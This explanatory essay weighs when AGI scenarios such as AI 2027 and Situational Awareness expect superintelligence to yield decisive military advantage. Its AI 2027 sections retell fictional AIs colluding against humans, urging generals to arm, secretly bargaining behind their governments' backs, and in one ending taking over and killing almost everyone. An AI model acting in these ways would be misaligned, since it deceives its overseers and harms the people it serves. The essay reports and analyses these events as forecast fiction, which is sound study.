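# When AGI scenarios expect superhuman AI to decide wars, and how well those dates hold up

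## What the scenarios are and what "militarily decisive" means

An AGI scenario is a dated narrative about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well as skilled people. It describes what the leading AI company builds in a given year and what companies, governments and armies do in the months after. Several scenarios published since 2023 continue to superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Their writers claim that the country controlling it could overturn the military balance within months or a few years.

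The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is an essay series with more argument than narrative, but he also thinks AGI by 2027 is plausible. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is a policy paper with no storyline, and they expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) surveyed statements of this kind and named the common belief the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever first builds superintelligence can easily neutralise every opponent's defences.

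Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, and they compare the result to US military war games about Taiwan. The comparison is fair, because a war game has to start on some date and the players can learn a lot from it even if that date is wrong.

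In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as one that detailed could be, and acknowledges that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. Every added event makes the whole story less probable. The military events come late and depend on most of what precedes them, so they are among the least probable events in the story.

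### The year in the title is a mode

When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note at the front to explain this and to state that they don't know when AGI will come, because many readers had thought they were confident in 2027.

The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, even though this person thinks there is an 82% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is the end of 2030. It is later than the mode because the uncertainty is lopsided, since AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive as late as 2060.

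A scenario is a third thing, a single path through all that uncertainty, and its author can set it in any year that seems likely enough to be worth the trouble. According to Lifland, the story's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication that median had slipped, though the team still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the group behind the scenario, records how far the two men's medians for AGI have moved:

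| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Two people who wrote the same story had forecasts three years apart on the day it came out. Nine months later, the gap was about four years. The group published the list partly because newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. When the same statistic is compared, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later by about two and a half years.

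Even if the start date is correct, the date of superintelligence remains uncertain. In the story, AI goes from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to surpassing all humans at everything over the course of 2027. The authors call that pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. The same progress could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, and five years from January 2027 is the end of 2031. Any military date has that uncertainty even before accounting for the time needed to develop weapons.

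### How AI research would speed itself up

The fast pace comes from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how the company uses its newest model in its research, which lets it train a better model sooner, and then uses that model the same way.

They track the loop with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The figure includes the time that experiments take. It leaves out the other source of progress, which is more computing power, and the authors credit that with about half of all progress so far. A multiplier of 4 therefore speeds up AI as a whole by only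 about 2, on their reckoning. (A strict even split gives 2.5: half the progress at the old speed, half at four times it.)

A high multiplier also doesn't last forever. In one hypothetical example, the cost of training a given model had been halving every year, and a multiplier of 100 makes it halve every 3.65 days. But it would halve perhaps only five to ten times before research hit diminishing returns and physical limits. Five to ten years of ordinary progress would happen in 18 to 37 days, and then progress would level off.

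By autumn 2026 there was some evidence that the loop had started. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Marketplace's *What happens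 if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR puts that share at about 80%. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its own estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's doubling refers to overall progress, but it can be roughly converted into a research multiplier. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute kept growing as before, then a doubled total means algorithms are improving three times as fast as before. Discounting the fifth of the speed-up that AI did not cause gives a research multiplier of a little over 2. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain about the same multiplier for the end of 2026. Mowshowitz reads the same report as putting Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. In August, the AI Futures Project had judged in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that reality was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

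The METR report is the best outside evidence available, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. The staff's own impressions don't settle the size of the speedup either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far above the doubling METR could find in the results.

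METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A set of tasks can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest task, and the best models had been close to that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's revision, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports at second hand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a human about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked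 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Real research work looks more like those open-ended tasks than like a benchmark. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put its agents' unaided success at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A 50% horizon on that work would be a few hours, far short of a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this gap to argue that forecasts extending METR's curve badly overstate what AI does inside the companies. He also argues that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implies. His objection is strong for military purposes, because designing and fielding a weapon is messy work with slow feedback. It is weaker against the claim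 that AI research itself is speeding up, because agents that fail half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work.

Forecasters have still shifted their dates sharply. Kokotajlo now writes that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him alongside warnings from others in the field. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027 at somewhat less than even, and thinks some people are overreacting. He adds that when progress is exponential, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

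### Two grades of advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that a country might gain if the loop runs and it gets superintelligence first. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and let the country decide its rivals' fate.

The difference between them is the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear powers protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. To overcome it, an attacker needs either a disarming strike, which destroys or disables the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, or a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survives. A decisive military advantage is superiority large enough to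 defeat or coerce a rival great power with acceptable losses, despite its nuclear weapons. It requires something close to the monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues' examples of weapons for subnuclear dominance are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that knock out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Their examples for the monopoly are sensors that reveal submarines by making the ocean transparent, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and an anti-missile system that stops a retaliatory strike. A country with plenty of advanced drones might still be unable to find submarines.

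A disarming strike also has to succeed more completely than a conventional campaign. A drone force that wins nine battles in ten has probably won the war, but destroying the same share of a rival's 300 warheads would leave 30 for retaliation. A forecast that AI-designed drones will outclass every army by some year is therefore not a forecast of when nuclear deterrence will end, and while deterrence lasts, the country with the drones has to be careful how it uses them.

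The monopoly won't necessarily come later. Hendrycks and colleagues class a devastating cyberweapon as subnuclear, but Amadori and colleagues list cyberwarfare that might completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate among the things the dominance doctrine expects. If such cyberwarfare were possible, the monopoly could arrive before the drone factories did.

### What has to happen before a military date comes true

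Dominance, as Amadori and colleagues set out the doctrine, runs from automated AI research to an uncatchable lead in AI, then to new weapons, then to neutralised opponents. They pass quickly over factories, permits and training, though wars depend on all of these. A fuller chain has seven links:

1. Superintelligence arrives.
2. One country has a lead, which is the calendar time by which its best AI is ahead of its rival's.
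3. Its AI designs weapons that work outside a simulation.
4. Factories produce them in quantity, after a production ramp from the first unit to full rate.
5. The state clears the way with land, power, money and waived regulations.
6. The armed forces adopt the weapons: they buy and test them, train people, and change doctrine and organisation to suit.
7. The rival's nuclear deterrent fails.

Subnuclear dominance needs only the first six steps in the chain, and a purely digital attack might skip most of the fourth and fifth. The whole chain also depends on the country controlling its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the point on which the dominance doctrine differs from the view that superintelligence would escape human control. If that view is right, no country has the advantage.

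If the seven links were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding by a given date, there would be about a 21% chance that all of them held. The true figure could be a good deal higher because the links aren't independent. For example, an AI good enough to design the weapons would presumably help design the factories too. But since all seven links must hold, someone can be fairly confident about the first and still doubt the date of a war.

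Time matters here as much as probability, because the rival is also building superintelligence. A six-month lead helps little if the factories and the training take two years, unless the gap in capability keeps widening in the meantime. Under the dominance doctrine, the gap will widen because the leading side pulls further ahead once AI does the research. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

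## AI 2027's military dates, step by step

Until October 2027, *AI 2027* is a single story. It then splits in two, when a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials has to decide what to do about Agent-4, a model that may be working against the company. In the race ending they vote 6–4 to keep using it, and in the slowdown ending they vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The race ending has the fuller military chronology:

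| Date in the race ending | Military development | Months before or after superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Pentagon contracts directly with OpenBrain, but integration is slow | 12–14 before |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2; US cyber attacks on DeepCent achieve little | 10 before |
| August 2027 | Officials fear for nuclear deterrence; Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese datacentres | 4 before |
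| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 0 |
| Mid-2028 | AI spreads through both armed forces; special economic zones open | about 6 after |
| End of 2028 | A million new robots a month | about 12 after |
| 2029 | Both sides "bristling with new weapons", then a peace deal | 13–24 after |
| Mid-2030 | AI takes over and kills almost everyone | about 30 after |

### Slow contracts, then a strike plan

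In late 2026, the Pentagon buys much more directly from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow its use of the technology. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify the contract type, an Other Transaction agreement, which frees the Pentagon from many of its usual purchasing rules. They say they aren't at all confident in that detail and chose it to be concrete.

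By February 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is a little worse than the best human hackers. But thousands of copies can work at once, and they find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The Department of Defense considers this hacking ability a critical advantage, so AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

That same month, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The President retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has put 40% of its AI computing power in a hardened zone cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

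By August 2027 in the scenario, AI is doing most of the research at OpenBrain, and defence officials are seriously considering possibilities that were hypothetical a year earlier. They worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, or be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent blind and defenceless. No later event in either ending bears these worries out, but the White House acts on them. It prepares to use emergency powers to give OpenBrain the datacentres of other American companies, and it asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort.

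Chinese leaders reason the same way, but from a weaker position. They expect small differences in AI now to become critical gaps in military capability later, and they have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, compared with 70% for American companies. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan because its chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese diplomats sound out the Americans about arms control but make no progress.

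The strike plan therefore comes four months before superintelligence and more than a year before the new weapons exist in significant numbers. If AI 2027 is right about how governments would react, a war could start well before either side has a military advantage, because each would act on what it expects the other to have soon.

### From superintelligence to the arms buildup

OpenBrain gets its first superhuman coder in March 2027. It can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and it is cheap enough to run in many copies. Superintelligence follows nine months later. By November, OpenBrain's executives and the officials overseeing them expect the newest model, Agent-5, to help with defence research, carry out untraceable cyber attacks on China and win the arms race decisively. China's leader fears that the US could soon bring down his government and offers unprecedented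 concessions in return for a pause, but the US President turns him down because America is winning.

Agent-5 has goals of its own and could plausibly launch a coup by December, but it doesn't try. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that people still have nuclear weapons and the lead in physical capabilities, so a rash move could let them stop Agent-5 for good. Even in AI 2027, then, superintelligence doesn't amount to military power until somebody builds the machines.

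Designing them takes little time because Agent-5's copies think about 200 times as fast as people do, so the first half of 2028 gives the copies roughly a century of working time. Agent-5 then persuades the US military that China is using its own AI to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles, interceptors and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can supply weapons to resist whatever China produces. Commanders are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop, but they go ahead. China's AIs make the same case in Beijing.

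Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary permits and regulations so that AI can direct factory construction. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. AI 2027 bases this figure on a guess that factories would convert about five times as fast as they did in the Second World War.

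Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and some makes consumer goods or weapons, so the million a month is not a count of weapons. AI 2027 gives no monthly figure for weapons alone.

In 2029, AI 2027 has insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones. It also has new interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. Both countries are arming and each of these weapons has a counter, so it isn't clear that either country is ahead.

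Later that year the two governments agree to stop. The AIs have proposed that both countries replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. They say it will want America and China to flourish, but they have designed it to serve themselves. The robot economy keeps spreading, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors. By then AI controls the political institutions that might have organised resistance.

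The AIs also stage part of the arms race. In early 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, agree to support each other's interests against the humans, and afterwards the AIs in each country urge its generals to arm. Two governments in full control of their AI might arm more slowly, but AI 2027 doesn't seem to predict that. In its slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal and the buildup is at least as fast.

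### The weapons in the footnote

The main text gives few details about what Agent-5 offers the Pentagon. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland add a list of five ideas, which they call "very incomplete".

- Autonomous undersea drones find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack together and prevent retaliation. Perhaps a few thousand would be needed.
- Small kamikaze drones fly without a control signal. A few spies could smuggle in large numbers of them and launch them at datacentres and military bases from a few kilometres away.
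- Agent-5 analyses intelligence, work that now occupies close to a million people in the US.
- Agent-5 takes on command and control, having proved the best American strategist in every war game.
- Agent-5 runs espionage and counterespionage, from hacking to interrogation.

Only the undersea drones threaten a rival's second-strike capability, and only the part at sea. Nothing on the list can find mobile missile launchers. Even if the drones sank every Chinese missile submarine, China would still have its land-based missiles, and the United States would have to rely on the new interceptors to stop them.

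The intelligence, command and espionage roles need only software, so the armed forces could start using AI for them in mid-2028. They would have to wait for factories to build several thousand submarine hunters. AI 2027 gives no date for any of the five roles, and no one sinks a submarine or launches the smuggled drones in either ending.

### The slowdown ending arms even sooner

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a more transparent but less capable model, so it loses its lead. By December 2027 the US and China have about equally capable AIs, and their hackers are deadlocked. American cyber attacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent's progress by about 25%. By February 2028 the US has regained a small lead and the slowdown has grown to 40%. That would matter a great deal in a close race, but it is a much smaller effect than officials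 had imagined in August, when they pictured an opponent left blind and defenceless.

China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. OpenBrain's newest model, Safer-3, outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and OpenBrain asks it to set out the options. America could do nothing and let China overtake it, compromise, or race until it can crush China militarily or bring it down from the inside without fighting. Safer-3 warns that China might foresee this and go to war, possibly with nuclear weapons. It gives no date for reaching that level of superiority, only "eventually". The President chooses to race, reasoning that China might not fight and that he could probably still make a deal before a war went nuclear.

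Both countries then announce special economic zones. OpenBrain starts converting car factories, and AI 2027 projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year, counting humanoids, autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment together. It never reports whether output reaches that rate. Design moves at superhuman speed, but the time it takes to buy, assemble and transport equipment limits production.

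Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4, and the special economic zones are running by May. Most of the robots go to factories and building sites, but the Pentagon gets first priority, and many of the robots are drones and missiles. The robot army is still much smaller than human armies, but its technology is much more advanced.

The treaty comes in July. DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge, and the two AIs work out a private bargain and a public treaty that both governments like. Each country will replace its chips with ones that run only a jointly designed AI, whose main purpose is to enforce the agreement. Once both countries have replaced most of their chips, either one would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other. The arms buildup slows over the summer.

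| Milestone | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | around mid-2028 | announced February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | end of 2028 | projected for mid-2028 |
| Peace deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Situation in 2030 | almost everyone is dead | coup in China, US-led world government |

The robots arrive about twelve months after superintelligence in the race ending and only two or three months after it in the slowdown ending, partly because construction in the slowdown ending starts before superintelligence. Measured from the start of the zones, the robots take roughly half a year or a little less in both endings. The race ending's twelve months therefore include about six before the zones got going. The twelve months describe the order of events in one story and shouldn't be read as AI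 2027's estimate of how long a superintelligence would need to build a robot industry.

### No war in either ending

Neither ending contains an open war between the US and China or a successful disarming strike. The two countries hack each other, but the plan for strikes on datacentres is never carried out. *AI 2027* forecasts that both powers would arm very fast and frighten each other badly.

The slowdown ending comes closest to victory by one side. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones assist a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government that the US obviously controls. But American weapons haven't overcome China's nuclear forces. The coup is possible because DeepCent-2 betrayed the Chinese government in July 2028, when it agreed to let Safer-4 overthrow that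 government in return for a larger share of the resources in space. This route to victory depends on China having given a disloyal AI so much control, which a more cautious government might not do.

In both endings, the AIs reach a settlement before the new weapons are tested against a nuclear power. AI 2027 may be right that superintelligences would rather bargain than fight, but a scenario that ends in a settlement can't show when a country would have a decisive military advantage. It gives dates for superintelligence, the robots and the takeover, but not for that advantage.

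### How sure the authors are

AI 2027 expresses much more confidence in its dates up to the end of 2026 than in anything later. The earlier dates mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research, and small errors in the forecast compound. From October 2027, a period that includes the whole arms buildup, the scenario guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. It compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

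*AI 2027* also compares its task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and describes its own task as further from any past case. Even co-author Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They found that progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario forecast, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought gave that category too much influence. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. AI was speeding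 up AI research less than forecast, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

The scenario has no armies or weapons factories in 2025, so this grade can't confirm or refute its military predictions. The closest predictions graded are about hacking and biological weapons. The graders judged AI very strong at helping human hackers but were unsure how well it could hack on its own. They thought its biological capabilities were on track with the scenario.

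If the 65% pace continued, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the story, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

Within a few months their forecasts moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder up from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

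With an automated coder in mid-2028, a year to reach superintelligence and another to build the factories, the revised military date would be roughly mid-2030, when production reaches a million robots a month. That is a year and a half later than in the race ending. Lifland's numbers put the date in the first half of the 2030s. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and neither man has published a date for the robots on this basis. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August shortened their forecasts slightly more, and by November Kokotajlo was back to expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027.

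### Moving the dates: a worked example

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. The scenario came out in April 2025, and in its race ending superintelligence arrives 32 months later, in December 2027. At 75% of that pace, those 32 months would take about 43 (32 ÷ 0.75), and superintelligence would arrive around November 2028.

The robots could then move in either of two ways. If industry still needs twelve months after superintelligence, the zones reach a million robots a month in late 2029. If the industrial work also runs at 75% of the pace, all 44 months from publication to the end of 2028 stretch to about 59, and the date is about March 2030. The same arithmetic works for other speeds:

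| Pace compared with the scenario | Superintelligence | Robots, if industry still takes 12 months | Robots, if industry slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2028 |
| 90% | April 2028 | April 2029 | May 2029 |
| 75% | November 2028 | November 2029 | March 2030 |
| 65% | May 2029 | May 2030 | December 2030 |

Both versions have arguments in their favor. If superhuman coders came later than March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland would also expect a slower climb from there to superintelligence, because the delay would suggest that the remaining problems are harder too. Something similar could be true of robots. But a delay in AI research wouldn't make a car factory slower to convert, and it would give companies longer to build ordinary robots first. AI 2027 relies on that experience of building robots, since in its slowdown ending Tesla and others already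 have large fleets by 2027. Keeping the twelve months fixed therefore seems the better guess, and a long delay might even shorten that period.

The method also assumes a constant pace, which looks doubtful now that METR has found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If AI research keeps accelerating, superintelligence could come earlier than the 75% row indicates, even if that row is accurate for 2025 and most of 2026.

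An error in how long the factories take after superintelligence could matter more than any of this. Slowing the scenario to 75% of full pace delays superintelligence by eleven months. If the factories took three years instead of one, the robot date would slip another two years, from November 2029 to November 2031, with no further delay in AI.

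## Situational Awareness and other scenarios with military dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. He writes much less about robots and factories than Kokotajlo and his co-authors do, but he makes a stronger military claim. He thinks superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces, which doesn't happen in either ending of *AI 2027*.

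He gives his dates in several chapters, and they don't line up perfectly, but together they make this sequence:

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2026 or 2027 | Washington becomes alarmed and debates a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| 2027 | AGI, with AI matching the best AI researchers by the end of the year |
| 2027 or 2028 | A government AGI project |
| 2028 or 2029 | Intelligence explosion under way |
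| By 2030 | Superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | The entire US arsenal "probably" obsolete |

### A decade of AI research in a year

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", given how much models improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In chapter II, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that AGI would then automate AI research. AI researchers read papers, run experiments and interpret the results on a computer, so automating their job doesn't require robots or laboratories.

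Aschenbrenner estimates the possible number of automated researchers from the number of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. He expects tens of millions of GPUs by 2027. At 2024 prices, an hour of GPU time cost as much as about 33,000 tokens (fragments of words) from a leading model, so 30 million GPUs could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, as he assumes, those GPUs could do as much thinking as 165 million people. He settles on roughly 100 million researchers and expects them soon to work at ten or more times human speed.

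He expects progress to speed up by much less. AI algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He thinks a million times more research effort would fit that decade into a year, a tenfold speed-up, and he calls this conservative. The estimate allows for steep diminishing returns, since it implies that each tenfold increase in effort speeds up progress by a little under 50%.

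He thinks the main bottleneck is computing power for experiments, because 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. He expects them to get ten times as much out of those chips by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting which experiments are worth running. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers are so valuable, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. Situational Awareness calls this perhaps the most compelling form of the objection. One likely explanation is that academics don't have the companies' chips, and automated researchers would be short of chips too.

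Aschenbrenner also has to show that the loop would continue as good ideas became harder to find. He asks whether each tenfold gain in progress makes further progress more or less than ten times harder. Algorithms had improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the research staff of a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold, so he concludes that the loop could sustain itself. But the companies were also adding computing power very quickly in those years, and in this calculation he attributes all the progress to the researchers.

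He includes a slower version in case the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate. In that version, AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by at least 3 times in 2027 or 2028, and by 10 times or more in 2028 or 2029, when superintelligence follows. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026 fits the first stage well. The next stage is a bigger test, because it requires AI to automate more than 90% of the research.

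### Why a lead of months needs a separate argument

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of advances in military technology in less than a decade. He expects superhuman hacking, robot armies, drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction and new defences against them. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the technological lead the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he estimates at 20 to 30 years.

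The numbers are consistent, since a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress if technology advances ten times as fast as usual. At the same rate, though, a six-month lead is worth only five years, and great powers regularly field equipment five years behind a rival's without becoming defenceless.

He therefore makes a different, more cautious argument for a lead of months. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI at about human level from AI far beyond it. Perhaps the first superintelligences would provide a decisive advantage even before anyone had deployed them widely. They might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small numbers of drones, or design biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. None of these needs a large robot industry, so this scenario would not need most of the factories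 in *AI 2027*. It depends heavily on how much superhuman hacking can do to a military, and he gives no evidence on that.

The nuclear claim applies mostly to the longer lead. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions or billions of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He says it "seems likely" that these systems would be enough to destroy a rival's deterrent preemptively. He doesn't estimate when any of them would be ready.

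The early 2030s look tight even by his own account, because he accepts that robots might cause a few years of delay while AI solves the remaining software problems, tests machines in the physical world and starts the first production lines. If superintelligence comes in 2030 and the delay lasts three years, the factories start to multiply in 2033. By then AI could have designed weapons so much better that the old arsenal is obsolete, but nobody would have them in large numbers.

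Pausing for safety would also reduce the military advantage. Situational Awareness suggests that the leading country might have to stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its AI is under control. A country with a two-year lead would still be ahead after that, but a six-month lead would be gone, along with the military advantage it was supposed to bring.

### The government project

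Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge well before any of this. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will begin by 2027 or 2028. The leading American companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks this needn't involve nationalisation, and that the companies' relationship with the Pentagon could resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

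The government project matters to Aschenbrenner's military dates because he thinks private companies can't stop China from stealing their models, and that neither country would have a lead if China stole a superintelligence. The government would also have to turn the AI into weapons and rebuild its forces around them.

Aschenbrenner cites two precedents for a government that reacts late and then moves fast. In March 2020, Congress committed more than 10% of GDP to the pandemic response within weeks of officials playing down the threat. The Manhattan Project took longer. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort started in December 1941. If Washington became alarmed in early 2027, a similar two-year delay would put the start of an AGI project in 2029. On his schedule, the intelligence explosion would already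 be under way by then.

### How his political forecasts have fared

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts as of late 2026, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he expected. He had called the controls on American chips prescient and wanted the government to go much further.

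He also wanted companies to build their computing clusters in the United States, not in dictatorships. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that companies have planned datacentres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where electricity is plentiful and regulation is light.

Aschenbrenner's government project is still an open question, since his window runs to 2028. The New Atlantis regards Project Stargate, a private venture to build datacentres for OpenAI, as a step in that direction. It is one in terms of money, since investors had committed roughly $100 billion to it. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year. But Aschenbrenner also predicted a government chain of command and a merger of the companies, which private investment doesn't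 provide. OpenAI and Anthropic were still separate private companies in November 2026.

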